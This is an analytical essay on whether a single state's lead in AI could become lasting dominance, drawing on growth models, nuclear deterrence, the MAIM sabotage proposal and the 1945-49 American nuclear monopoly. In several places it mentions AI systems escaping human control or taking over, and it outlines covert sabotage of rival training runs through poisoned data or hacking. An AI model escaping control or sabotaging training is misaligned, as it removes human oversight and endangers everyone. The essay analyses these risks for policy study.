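# Could One State's Dominance in AI Last, or Would It Be a Passing Phase?

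## What would it mean for one state to dominate AI, and for that to be stable?

One state dominates artificial intelligence (AI) when its lead lets it impose its will on every other state, on any matter it treats as vital. No state can do this today, but several strategies for advanced AI aim at such a lead or would produce one. Most of them cast the United States as the leader and China as the rival, although the definitions apply to any state. President Donald Trump has summed up the aim as "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes him and responds that at most one party could win, with no guarantee that it would be the United States. The technology at stake is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans, or superintelligence, which would far exceed the best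 humans at virtually all of them.

It is less clear what the winner would do next. In *'Winning' AI Arms Races*, the essayist Gwern Branwen asks advocates of a race this question. He supposes that the United States reaches AGI a year before China, or two at most. Its success proves that AGI is possible, other countries start crash programmes and copy or steal what they can, and for about a year the leader alone commands millions of AGIs. In that year it could hack the Chinese programmes on a massive scale, or lobby the United Nations to ban rival AGIs and approve air strikes on the Chinese mainland. It could share or license the technology to buy China off. Or it could do nothing and enjoy growth above 10% until the rival systems arrive. Branwen suspects that governments would reject the drastic options and choose some easier stopgap. He also rejects the reply that the AGIs will think of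 something, because their advice is useless if the leader is unwilling to carry out any plan that would work. He adds that the leaders of the Manhattan Project should have asked themselves the same question once they had no German or Japanese rival to beat.

The challenge is strongest if the rival does catch up in a year or two. Someone who expects the lead to widen in that time can reply that a year is enough. But *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) uses that reply to argue against racing. If superintelligence gives a decisive military advantage and states put their survival first, rivals have strong reason to act before the leader builds it. According to the paper, the race raises the risk of war between great powers, of losing control of the AI, and of damage to liberal democracy at home.

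### Degrees of dominance

Writers use "winning" for several different positions. The weakest is a commercial lead, in which one country's firms sell the best models and own most of the compute (the chips and data centres that train and run AI). Other countries may depend on those firms, but they can still say no to that country's government. A stronger position is unipolarity, the international relations term for a system in which one state is far more powerful than any other but the others remain independent. A unipolar power has great influence, but it still has to be careful with a weaker state that has nuclear weapons.

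A state with a decisive strategic advantage, or DSA, would not need to take such care. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term for a lead, technological or otherwise, large enough to permit complete world domination. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that the advantage is relative to its time, so a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might achieve little now. It also says that domination may be much harder to achieve than the ability to threaten destruction. A state that can destroy its rivals does not have a DSA if they can still destroy it.

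*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) defines a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) more strictly than Bostrom does, as the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes across all levers of power and to sustain that position indefinitely. Under this definition, an advantage that lapsed after ten years was never a DSA. Bostrom's looser definition is better here because it doesn't settle in advance whether dominance lasts.

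Whether any state could reach a DSA is in dispute. Patell and Guest point out that the leader would have to push the expected harm from retaliation below disastrous levels, which requires a set of demanding technical conditions to hold at once. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) raises a separate doubt about the size of the gap. The leader's opponent in a race would have systems only slightly behind its own, and very advanced AI may not be decisive against those, though it might well overpower an opponent with only today's systems.

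The most extreme form of dominance is a singleton, which Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy and control the major features of its domain, including taxation and territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic or a world dictatorship, but also a superintelligent machine or even a moral code that everyone follows and enforces. Bostrom also describes how an agency with a decisive lead in AI could become a singleton by using its superiority to stop others from catching up, especially in the technologies on which its security depends. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a related step, in which a country at the technological frontier makes a temporary advantage permanent by seizing sources of power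 that nobody has yet exploited.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", which holds that AI systems will take over AI research, the leader's gap will become impossible to close, new weapons will follow, and the leader will halt all other AI programmes by threat or by force. The rival "extinction doctrine" holds that progress will be just as fast but that nobody will keep control of the result. Under the third, the "replacement doctrine", AI takes over much human work but gives no state the means to defeat all the others. Amadori and colleagues note that even if the dominance doctrine is right, it is unclear whether the winning state could remain stable at home.

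For the question of permanence, dominance requires more power than unipolarity does but less than a singleton does. A dominant state must be able to stop a nuclear-armed rival from building a competing AI. A commercial lead cannot do this, and unipolarity alone does not guarantee it. In the terms of *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, relations between states would change from anarchy, where no authority stands above them, to hierarchy. Starting from a singleton would assume too much, because a singleton can by definition fend off every challenge, and the question is whether a dominant state could.

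### Endgames and fates

Branwen asks for an exit plan. *AI Governance Needs a Theory of Victory*, a paper from the research group Convergence Analysis, offers a way to judge one. It borrows the word "endgame" from chess, where players study the final positions first because the earlier moves only make sense in relation to them. In AI governance, an endgame is a state in which the risk that AI destroys or permanently cripples humanity is negligible, either indefinitely or for long enough that people can plan their future with care. A theory of victory consists of an endgame and a strategy for reaching it.

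Convergence Analysis sets two tests for the endgame. Its expected time to failure should be several hundred or several thousand years, and it should keep humanity's options open, so that nobody locks in a dystopia or a merely mediocre world. The strategy must also be plausible and prescribe actions, which rules out "getting lucky."

One endgame that Convergence Analysis examines, the "AI Leviathan", is close to single-state dominance. A well-controlled AI system, or an agency equipped with one, enforces a monopoly on the most powerful AI. Several states might set it up together, or the first state to get there might impose it on the rest. Convergence Analysis finds the idea plausible if technical control is solved, but badly underspecified, since it leaves open who would build the Leviathan and how anyone would make it serve humanity's collective interests. *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*,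 by Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues, compares nine visions of how the world might get through the transition to powerful AI. A larger American lead over China looks less valuable in the visions that try to preserve an international balance of power.

Suppose that a state does reach dominance. Its order can then meet one of three fates:

- It endures, and the state or its successors keep control for as long as anyone can usefully foresee.
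- It decays into rivalry. A hidden AI programme succeeds, enforcement grows lax, or the state weakens from within. Patell and Guest observe that adversaries might expect as much from the start, either because they hope to catch up in AI or because they count on finding some other strategic advantage.
- It hands over, and the state passes its control of AI to institutions that others share in governing.

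AI systems that escape control would end the order as well, by removing the state itself rather than by restoring its rivals.

*Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, a forum essay, classifies possible futures from an earlier point, before anyone has won. It predicts that advanced AI will upset the balance between states too severely for the upheaval to last long, and that it can settle in three ways. In a unipolar outcome, one nation gains a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) and uses it to steer the future. In a multipolar outcome, no nation has a DSA until at least the end of the century. In an existential catastrophe, humanity is gone or has permanently lost power.

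The essay illustrates each type with short stories. In the unipolar stories, a project stays secret until it is unbeatable, or rivals discover it but accept token concessions while it keeps improving. The multipolar stories include a single international project under inspection, and a stand-off that keeps the leading states level until they reach a treaty. The essay also counts as multipolar a story in which a state wins a DSA and then uses its superintelligence to give up its own power and grant all humans a roughly equal say. That label fits awkwardly, because the state is handing over dominance it has already won.

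| Outcome | Chance that the leading project attempts it | Chance that the attempt avoids catastrophe | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unipolar | 2/3 | 1/4 | about 17% |
| Multipolar | 1/3 | 3/4 | 25% |
| Existential catastrophe | | | about 58% |

These figures are one author's guesses, and changing a single input can alter them greatly. If half of unipolar attempts avoided catastrophe, rather than a quarter, the unipolar share would double to 33% and catastrophe would fall to 42%. A commenter objected that the essay assumes AGI will bring a recognised DSA before it becomes an existential danger. The author replied that AI takeover was the most likely outcome, and that a human DSA required both a large secret lead and a way to control superintelligence, an "unlikely intersection". The essay also assumes that whoever holds a DSA will entrench it, so the 17% is the chance of reaching dominance,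 and the essay does not estimate how long dominance would last.

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* leaves out international coordination, so it has no multipolar outcome. Its race ends with a winner who holds a decisive strategic advantage (DSA), with a loss of control, or with a war that the laggards start once they see that waiting will weaken their position. These outcomes depend on AI automating AI research. If progress levels off before then, according to the paper, no single factor will probably decide the outcome, and the future is much harder to predict.

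### Stability in numbers

Stability is easier to reason about as a rate than as a yes-or-no property. An order's hazard rate is the chance per year that it will end, given that it has survived so far, and a stable order is one with a low hazard rate. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord 2023) gives the general rule that the chance of surviving to time t is e^(−H), where H is the total hazard accumulated by then. At a constant hazard rate of 1% a year, the chance of lasting a century is 0.99^100, or about 37%. At 0.1% a year it is about 90%. When the rate is constant, the expected lifetime is one divided by the rate, so for an order to last a thousand years on average, its hazard rate can be at most 0.1% a year.

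A dominant state would face several dangers at once, including a covert AI programme that escapes its monitoring, a revolt by other states, a breakdown of government at home, and AI systems that slip out of control. If these four are independent and each has a 1% chance per year of ending the state's dominance, that dominance has about a 2% chance of lasting a century, even though each danger looks tolerable alone. To reduce the combined risk to 0.1% per year, the state would have to keep each danger near 0.025%, or one chance in 4,000. If the dangers tended to occur together, the chance of lasting a century would be higher than 2%, but no higher than the 37% that any one of them alone would allow.

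| Hazard rate | Chance of lasting 20 years | 100 years | 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 82% | 37% | under 0.01% |
| 0.1% a year | 98% | 90% | 37% |
| Four independent dangers at 1% each | 45% | 2% | practically nil |
| 1% at first, then falling by a twentieth each year | 88% | 82% | 82% |

The rates are illustrative, because such an order has never existed and nobody can measure how likely it is to end in a given period. A handover also counts as an end in this calculation, though many people would consider it a success.

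In the last row, unlike the others, the hazard starts at 1% and shrinks so quickly that the total over all future time never exceeds about 0.2, which leaves an 82% chance of never ending. Ord notes that anything whose cumulative hazard stays bounded has a nonzero chance of lasting forever. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* argues that a strategy for existential risk should therefore keep pushing the yearly risk down instead of holding it at a low constant level. A commenter there thought a constant rate would do just as well if it were low enough to mean millions of years between failures, and the essay's author agreed.

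*What is existential security?* suggests that existential risk in general could fall because knowledge and institutions go on protecting later generations, and perhaps because the stock of dangerous new technologies is limited. A dominant state might likewise get better at enforcement with practice, which would lower its hazard rate. The rate could also rise, for example if cheaper chips brought a covert programme within reach of more people every year. Even a falling rate may not fall fast enough for the order to last indefinitely. If it falls only in proportion to one over the order's age, the cumulative hazard still grows without limit and the order eventually ends.

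An order's survival can also raise estimates of how long it will last without making it any stronger. Ord shows this with a constant but unknown annual rate of collapse, where every rate between zero and 2% is equally likely. Over twenty years the forecast is almost the same as for a known 1%. Over a thousand years, however, the chance of survival is about 5%, against less than one in ten thousand at a known 1%, because the long-run average depends mostly on the possible orders with the lowest rates. An observer who sees the order reach its fiftieth year should therefore expect it to last longer than he did at the start. The effect fades if the rate is known to be above some minimum. A comment under *The discount rate is not zero* applies the same reasoning to civilisation, and gives AI police systems that enforce a ban on wars of mass destruction for billions of years as an example of a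 very low rate. The commenter argues that if such a low rate is even 50% likely, life expectancy is already enormous. That may hold for averages over immense spans of time, but it gives little assurance that any particular state will survive the next century.

### Stable orders and good ones

This arithmetic doesn't measure whether an order deserves to last. Bostrom thinks a singleton could be good, bad or neutral. A good one could end arms races and solve other coordination problems that many independent powers may be unable to solve. But if a singleton goes bad, he writes, "a whole civilization goes bad". It would face none of the checks that he says limit the damage when an ordinary state fails: competitors overtake it, neighbours invade or intervene, people emigrate, foreign technology comes in, and the example of happier countries encourages reform or revolution.

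Most items on that list are also hazards in the sense used above. Foreign competition and the appeal of a better example make misrule easier to end, but they also make any dominant order, good or bad, less likely to survive. A state that drove its hazard rate towards zero by removing them all would also lose the usual means of correcting its mistakes. Bostrom's partial remedy is for a good singleton to deliberately preserve a variety of societies within itself. Convergence Analysis's second test, that an endgame should keep humanity's options open, has the same purpose. An order could meet the first test for thousands of years without ever meeting the second.

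## Would a lead in AI grow or shrink over time?

According to the dominance doctrine, nobody will be able to catch up with the leader once AI systems take over AI research. As Amadori and colleagues describe the reasoning, human experts would no longer limit the pace, and shortages of compute or energy might not limit it for long either, because the same systems can help design faster and more efficient chips. The quality of a country's AI would then determine how fast it improves, so even a small lead could only grow. The doctrine also rests on the assumptions that superintelligence may be only a few years away and that the leader will keep its AI under control.

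The rival view comes from the economics of earlier technologies. Countries that fall behind can invest, copy and catch up, and they have usually done so. On this view, the only question is how quickly they will catch up.

### A constant delay and a growing gap

Suppose the follower stays exactly one year behind the leader. If both economies double every year, the leader always produces twice as much as the follower. If instead the leader's output follows the curve 1/(T − t), where t is today's date and T is the date at which output becomes infinite, the follower's output a year behind on the same curve is 1/(T + 1 − t). The ratio of the leader's output to the follower's is then 1 + 1/(T − t), which rises as T approaches.

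| Time left until T | Leader's output relative to the follower's | Time the leader needs to double its output |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 1.3 times | 18 months |
| 1 year | 2 times | 6 months |
| 6 months | 3 times | 3 months |
| 0.1 years | 11 times | 18 days |

The follower makes no mistakes here, and its lag does not lengthen. The ratio grows only because growth speeds up each year. A lag in months is therefore a poor measure of the balance of power unless one also knows how fast the leader is advancing.

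Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) asks whether a country could gain a decisive strategic advantage through growth alone, without attacking anyone. Today a country cannot turn its output directly into more workers. With AGI and capable robots it could, and those workers would produce more output, which would pay for still more workers. Davidson models output at time t as Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is starting output and k is a constant. Output in this equation becomes infinite at time 1/(kY₀), so the larger economy reaches that point first. He notes that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth this much.

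Suppose one country has 60% of world output, a bloc has the other 40%, and the two don't trade with or copy each other. The country's share reaches 67% when its output has doubled, 86% when it has grown tenfold, and 98% when it has grown a hundredfold. Near-total economic dominance therefore requires the country to stay on the growth curve through an enormous expansion.

No real economy can follow the curve all the way to T, because output cannot be infinite. Two months before T, the leader would already have to double its factories, mines and power stations within a month, and the pace would keep rising. Forethought considers doublings within weeks plausible at the limits of technology, but estimates that physical capital would take about a year to double soon after AGI. The size of a lead depends heavily on the maximum growth rate. If two countries follow the same path a year apart, the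 gap settles at twofold if growth levels off at one doubling a year, fourfold at a doubling every six months, and about 4,000-fold at a doubling every month.

Even a 4,000-fold gap could be temporary, because the leader stops growing once it reaches the limits of technology, and the others then catch up. Davidson sees one way for the leader to prevent this, by taking unowned resources while it is still ahead. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that controlled most of the solar system's energy would keep its economic lead even after everyone had the same technology. It is unclear whether a country with 60% of world output could take much more than 60% of those resources, especially if other countries expected it to try.

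Trade among other countries makes it even harder for one country to outgrow them. If the rest of the world trades freely among itself, it grows as one large economy, and a single country can outgrow it only by starting with more than half of world output. The United States has about a quarter. Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and Davidson estimates that a comparable gain would take the United States to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half, so as a bloc they could start to outgrow the rest of the world sooner than a single state could.

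However, a bloc can split more easily than a single state. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy, of whom 51 band together and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. Members who foresee this may refuse to join in the first place. A shared ideology or binding commitments might hold a bloc together, while a single country has a government that can stop part of it from breaking away.

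### When a lead feeds on itself

Davidson's curve is based on an assumption of acceleration. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report from the research organisation RAND, does not assume that a lead will grow or shrink, and asks what would make a temporary lead grow. He says a leader has a "decisive economic advantage" when its gains widen the gap faster than the follower can close it. Such an advantage need not bring political or military control, and he does not claim that it must be permanent.

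His model has two economies, a leader and a follower. Both produce a single good with capital, human workers and AI, and AI can replace a human at any task. Sytsma follows three gaps between them: x, the gap in the quality of their AI; z, the gap in how widely they use it; and h, the gap in the hardware that runs it. He measures each as the logarithm of a ratio, so that zero means parity. After the leader's initial head start has faded, the gaps change as follows:

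- Rate of change of x = λₓx + β × (the smaller of z and h)
- Rate of change of z = ρx + λ_z z − τ × (the amount by which z exceeds h, if it does)
- Rate of change of h = μy + λₕh, where y is the resulting gap in income

The Greek letters stand for the strength of each effect. Wider use of AI produces experience that improves it (β), better AI spreads more widely (ρ), and higher income pays for more hardware (μ). A shortage of hardware limits use (τ). The three λ terms describe how each gap changes by itself. If λ is negative, the gap shrinks as the follower copies the leader; at −0.14, it halves in five years. If λₓ is positive, better AI helps the leader improve its AI even faster, which is the intelligence explosion of the dominance doctrine.

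When hardware is plentiful and investment responds quickly, the gap shrinks if λₓ + λ_z is negative and λₓλ_z is larger than βρ. Here λₓ and λ_z are the rates at which the two gaps between the economies would each change on their own, and β and ρ are the strengths of the links between them. In Sytsma's illustrative "scaling wall" case, both gaps change at a rate of −0.25 and the links are weak (β = 0.05, ρ = 0.1). Since 0.0625 is larger than 0.005, the economies return to parity. In Sytsma's "development flywheel" case, both rates are −0.2, but the links are very strong (β = ρ = 0.9). Since 0.04 is smaller than 0.81, the leader pulls away even though each gap would close on its own. Scarce hardware can slow the leader, but it can also protect the lead if the leader spends its extra income on building capacity faster than the follower can afford to.

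Nobody knows the true values, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn from wide ranges and head starts of 3 to 24 months. In about 21% of the runs, the economies were converging. In about 51%, the leader had at least a hundred times the follower's income within 20 years. In the remaining 28%, the economies were diverging slowly, and the leader was on average only about 30% richer after 20 years. A longer head start mainly made the divergence more extreme and hardly changed the share of runs that converged.

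The 51% depends heavily on the range Sytsma chose for λₓ and is not a forecast. Values were drawn evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about five-eighths of the runs had an intelligence explosion from the outset. Those runs account for 96% of the hundredfold gaps. Roughly 78% of them reached a hundredfold gap, against 5% or 6% of the runs without an explosion. Someone who gave self-reinforcing AI research a one-in-five chance, and accepted everything else in the model, would put the chance of a hundredfold gap at about 20%.

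The upper limit of 0.50 is a guess based on other guesses. Sytsma starts with software progress that doubles the effective power of AI every six months, supposes that automated research makes this four times as fast, counts half of the gain towards AI quality, and assumes that the leader keeps a quarter of the speed-up despite copying by the follower. If the leader kept only a tenth, the limit would be about 0.2. The model therefore cannot settle the argument between the dominance doctrine and its critics, because how much of a gain the leader keeps despite copying is a large part of their disagreement.

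Sytsma also tested whether the follower could still prevent a hundredfold gap once the leader was five times richer. The more forceful of his two policies restricts the leader's chips, supply chains and ability to expand. At medium strength, it succeeded in about two-thirds of the cases without an intelligence explosion, but in only 6% of the cases with one. Acting earlier helped, and the policy worked in about a quarter of the cases with an explosion when it was applied early and at full strength.

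The equations favour extreme outcomes because they keep the strength of catch-up constant, whereas a follower that is far behind has more to copy and more reason to try. Sytsma acknowledges that if catch-up grew stronger as the gap widened, the gap would become very large but would not grow without limit. He also leaves out alliances and the possibility of AI systems escaping control.

### How followers catch up

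Davidson, of Forethought, considers copying the most serious objection to his argument. A follower only has to reproduce technologies that the leader had to discover. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades in the twentieth century by adopting what others had already worked out. Followers in AI can also copy the leader in several ways.

The most direct way for a rival to catch up is to steal a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. A thief with the weights can run the model without paying to train it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) claims that a spy needs only an unpatched flaw in Slack or the iPhone to get into most AI companies' projects. Insiders are another risk, and burying the computers underground would not remove it.

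A state that steals a model's weights still needs chips to run it. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a nation's power to depend on both how capable its AI is and how many chips it has to run it. A follower with the leader's best model and a tenth of its chips could run only about a tenth as many copies. In Sytsma's equations, one successful theft would close the gap in quality but leave the gaps in use and hardware unchanged. The leader's greater experience would then begin to reopen the gap in quality, so a follower that relied on theft would have to keep stealing.

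If a company sells access to its AI over the internet, a competitor can buy access and train its own model on the answers. This method, called distillation, doesn't require a break-in. A follower can learn only from the outputs it collects, so a leader that keeps its best model for its own research gives followers nothing from that model to train on, but it also gives up the revenue from selling access.

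Followers can also narrow a lead by imitating the leader. When the American company OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, it published a graph showing that performance improved when the model used more computing power to answer. Forethought thinks that the announcement alone made similar systems much easier to build. The Chinese developer DeepSeek then copied and improved on American training methods for its R1 model. A country that obtains a robot or a chip can also take it apart to learn how it works. Falling training costs help followers reproduce older capabilities.

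The leader's companies would spread much of the technology deliberately. AGI supplies thinking, but making things also takes workers, machines and raw materials, most of which are outside the United States. Davidson gives the example of American AI systems telling German workers how to build better robots in German factories. Both sides gain, and if several American companies compete for the contract, the German firm may keep most of the profit. The robots would be in Germany, and the next generation that they build may be there too. To prevent this, the American government would have to block sales that its companies want to make, and accept slower growth now in exchange for a larger share later.

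A commenter on the forum version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* expects leaks to stop once AIs do the research inside a data centre, because no human employee would know the secrets and no human spy could join the team. The leader's AIs would also defend its computers better than a less advanced rival could attack them. The commenter thinks even a small nation could then outgrow the rest of the world if it had a head start of years, or perhaps months, and nobody attacked it or imposed a severe embargo.

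The commenter's argument is strong for secrets that stay inside the data centre but weaker for an economy. A lead in research brings wealth only when people use the results, and using them exposes them to others. The leader can earn more by exporting freely, but that gives followers more to copy. If it keeps everything at home, it must do without foreign factories and suppliers. No country makes every part of an advanced chip today, and to do so alone the United States would have to recreate the Dutch company ASML's knowledge of the machines that print chips.

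Davidson concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to stop others from copying it. He thinks the most likely version of this is an American-led bloc that extends today's export controls on AI chips in order to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized power might also make the effort. An ordinary democratic government would find it harder to shut out friendly democracies and make its own people poorer to gain supremacy.

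### Would nuclear deterrence survive?

Whether a leader could dominate a follower that has nuclear weapons depends on more than economic size. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two levels of military advantage that AI might bring. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could subdue its adversaries in most kinds of conflict but would still have to fear their nuclear weapons. It might have a cyberweapon that destroys a country's infrastructure all at once, or far better drones. With a "strategic monopoly", it could also defeat those nuclear weapons and so decide its rivals' fate. That might require sensors that find every submarine, a way to locate every mobile launcher, or a missile defence that stops whatever survives a first strike.

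Only a strategic monopoly amounts to a decisive strategic advantage. Subnuclear dominance is closer to unipolarity, and it falls far short of a monopoly because a first strike has to be almost perfect. Suppose a rival has 100 launchers and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each. If the chances are independent, the attacker destroys all of them only 37% of the time. To have a 90% chance of destroying them all, it needs a success rate of about 99.9% against each launcher. Real failures would not be independent, because one mistaken assumption about the rival's decoys could spare many launchers at once.

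The political scientist James Fearon expects that even with AGI, states will have neither a reliable disarming strike nor a perfect defence. This is the editors' account of his essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. The defender can add decoys, move its weapons at random, disconnect its command systems from outside networks and find other ways to deliver a warhead, while the attacker cannot rehearse the real operation. Even a state with a huge economic and conventional military lead could not safely invade a nuclear-armed peer.

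Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani reach a similar view in an interview with Rodriguez on the 80,000 Hours podcast. They accept that AI could improve targeting, but think physics and countermeasures would limit the gain. They also think an attacker can hardly be confident in a plan it cannot test against the actual target. An article in Lawfare goes further and argues that nuclear deterrence, rather than AGI itself, remains the most important element of the AGI race.

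The opposing argument is that the leader could move faster than its rivals can respond. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* suggests that by the mid-2030s AI-assisted research could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by a factor of ten. The leader could then quickly build what a disarming strike requires, while a country with weaker AI struggled to build countermeasures in time. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* similarly argues that a defender could enlarge its arsenal, keep it on higher alert or look for allies, but the attacker would counter each step faster than the defender could adapt. He estimates that the leader would need two to five years to become capable of such a strike once its lead in AI was large enough. He also notes that more accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads, which might reduce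 civilian deaths from millions to tens of thousands and make leaders more willing to consider a strike.

These arguments are partly about different things. Fearon's countermeasures are cheap compared with the systems needed to defeat them, and a defender who knows what is coming can begin early. Faster research doesn't remove the problem of testing, since the attacker's knowledge of the target limits how accurate a simulation can be. But his case is weaker against a lead that keeps growing for many years, because the defender must then keep finding new countermeasures with tools that fall further behind the leader's. The lead must also last through Pimpale's two to five years. The leader probably runs out of time before it can disarm anyone if rivals catch up within a year or two, as in Branwen's example, but it has time to try if the gap widens for a decade, as in Sytsma's explosive runs.

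Leaders' beliefs also matter. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, points out that a government may act on the fear of a disarming strike even if one is technically impossible. The contest could therefore turn violent even if Fearon is right about the weapons.

### Sabotage as a limit on the lead

Hendrycks and colleagues predict that rivals would sabotage the leader's AI project before its advantage was complete. They call the resulting stand-off "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), by analogy with the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Rivals have reason to stop a state that races for a monopoly, because it would endanger everyone if it lost control of its AI and would have them at its mercy if it kept control.

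Rivals could begin with spying and then move to covert sabotage, using insiders to tamper with the training data or hackers to make a training run go subtly wrong. Failed runs are common and results vary, so the victim might not realise that anyone had interfered. The next steps would be open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants, then missile strikes on the data centres. As a last resort, the rivals could threaten targets unrelated to AI.

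Hendrycks and colleagues think the leader could not protect its data centres well. Those above ground are exposed to hypersonic missiles. Underground ones would take three to five times as long to build, cost several hundred billion dollars in total and still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a stalemate in which no state dares to make an all-out attempt at dominance. Maintaining the stalemate would require measures such as an understanding that nobody fortifies data centres, agreed warnings about what each side would do, and inspections that separate ordinary AI services from threatening projects.

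Hendrycks and colleagues describe an "intelligence recursion" in which AI systems carry out AI research without human help. They imagine 10,000 copies of a system that researches at 100 times human speed. Even if all these copies made AI development only ten times faster, a decade of progress would take a year. The winner's advantage would be tempting because it might last for years or even indefinitely, but Hendrycks and colleagues believe that a full-speed recursion would probably end in loss of control.

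MAIM would stop a lead from maturing only if rivals detect the dangerous project in time and are willing to act. Modest sabotage may not be enough. If a follower that is a year behind delays the leader by six months, it is still six months behind and has revealed its methods. Sytsma's results also suggest that when AI speeds up AI research, measures that slow the leader's growth quickly become less effective the longer rivals wait. His simulated policies did not destroy anything the leader had already built, so the results are weak evidence about the effects of a missile attack.

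Outside powers may also need time to join forces. *On the Baker-Anthropic Conversation, Power Acquisition and Escape Velocity*, a forum post, argues that a would-be hegemon succeeds if it becomes self-sustaining before its opponents recognise the threat, agree on a response and carry it out. Napoleon's France, Nazi Germany and Imperial Japan all moved fast at first, then slowed down and were defeated by coalitions. The post predicts that a very fast transition to superintelligence would produce American hegemony, while one that took decades would give China and the middle powers many chances to unite. The three cases fit the argument, but the post uses them as illustrations and doesn't examine cases where no coalition formed.

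A commenter there adds a reason why a leader might keep growing where earlier powers stalled. Large organisations usually become harder to coordinate as they expand, but copies of the same AI may cooperate much better than different people or AIs from rival companies do. This would remove one of the limits on size.

MAIM assumes that a state can disable a nuclear-armed rival's AI project without starting a nuclear war. If that is true when the two sides are nearly level, a leader with subnuclear dominance might also be able to keep disabling its rivals' projects while their nuclear weapons remained intact. It could then dominate AI without a strategic monopoly, which MAIM's advocates do not intend, as long as its rivals preferred a damaged AI programme to nuclear war. They might not, once they understood that the sabotage was meant to be permanent. Fearon's argument gives more reason to think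 that a nuclear power is safe from invasion than that its data centres are safe from sabotage.

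## What happened to the American nuclear monopoly?

From the summer of 1945 until August 1949, the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. No other state has held such a powerful technology alone, so these four years are the closest precedent for a monopoly on advanced AI. American officials offered to put the bomb under international control, while guarding its secrets and buying up uranium. Some people urged them to use threats or war to stop the Soviet Union from building its own, but they did neither. The Soviet bomb came sooner than most of these officials expected.

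Convergence Analysis thinks the United States had a decisive strategic advantage, or at least the threat of one, during its nuclear monopoly. Declassified US government figures show that the American arsenal was much weaker than that suggests.

| Year | American bombs | Soviet actions |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | Stalin orders a crash programme to build the bomb |
| 1946 | 9 | Moscow rejects the American plan for international control |
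| 1947 | 13 | Communists take full control of Poland after a rigged election |
| 1948 | 50 | Communists seize power in Czechoslovakia; the Soviet Union blockades West Berlin |
| 1949 | 170 | The Soviet Union tests its own bomb |

The early bombs were also stored in parts, and a large crew needed about two days to put one together. The United States had a monopoly on the bomb but not dominance in the sense used here, because a dominant state could have forbidden everything in the right-hand column.

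### The offer to share control

In January 1946 the American secretary of state set up a committee on atomic energy under his deputy, Dean Acheson. David Lilienthal chaired its group of consultants, which included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) doubted that inspectors could police national atomic programmes. The same mines and reactors can supply both power stations and bombs, so a government could build them lawfully and switch to weapons later.

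*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed an international Atomic Development Authority. It would own or lease all useful deposits of uranium and thorium, keep searching for new ones, and run the dangerous plants itself. Cheating would be easier to recognise because any government that mined uranium for itself would be breaking the rules, whatever its stated purpose. The authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that if one country seized those on its soil, the others would have plants of their own and time to respond.

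Bernard Baruch, a financier chosen by President Truman, presented the plan to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. Baruch kept the plan's proposed authority but added punishments for violators that no member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would stop making bombs and give up those it had, but only once the controls were working.

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied on 19 June, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials. Moscow wanted the opposite order, with a treaty banning the bomb first, the destruction of existing bombs within three months, and controls afterwards. It objected to losing its veto in an organisation where the United States could usually count on a majority. It also objected to foreigners owning mines and inspecting industry on Soviet soil while the Americans still had their bombs.

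Both governments faced a commitment problem. The United States could find reasons to keep its bombs after the Soviet Union had opened its territory, and the Soviet Union could refuse the inspectors after the United States had destroyed its bombs, although the Americans would still know how to build more. In December 1946 the UN's Atomic Energy Commission endorsed the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not go ahead without Soviet consent. The original version probably would not have done much better, since Stalin's crash programme was already under way when the consultants began work.

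### Secrecy, uranium and the Soviet bomb

In 1946 Congress made it a crime to share atomic secrets, even with Britain, which had helped to build the bomb. But the physicist Klaus Fuchs had already passed the design of the Nagasaki bomb to Soviet intelligence in 1945, and the first Soviet bomb was a close copy. Within days of Hiroshima, the American government had also published an official account of the project that showed every other country which methods had worked. The Soviet Union still had to find ore, build reactors and extract plutonium. Historians commonly estimate that spying saved it a year or two.

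The United States also tried to keep its monopoly by controlling the supply of uranium. From 1944 it and Britain bought up uranium, especially the rich ore of the Belgian Congo. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, believed that the Soviet Union had little good ore and might need as long as twenty years to build a bomb. But uranium is not rare, and Soviet engineers used stocks captured in Germany, mines in eastern Germany and Czechoslovakia, and poorer deposits at home.

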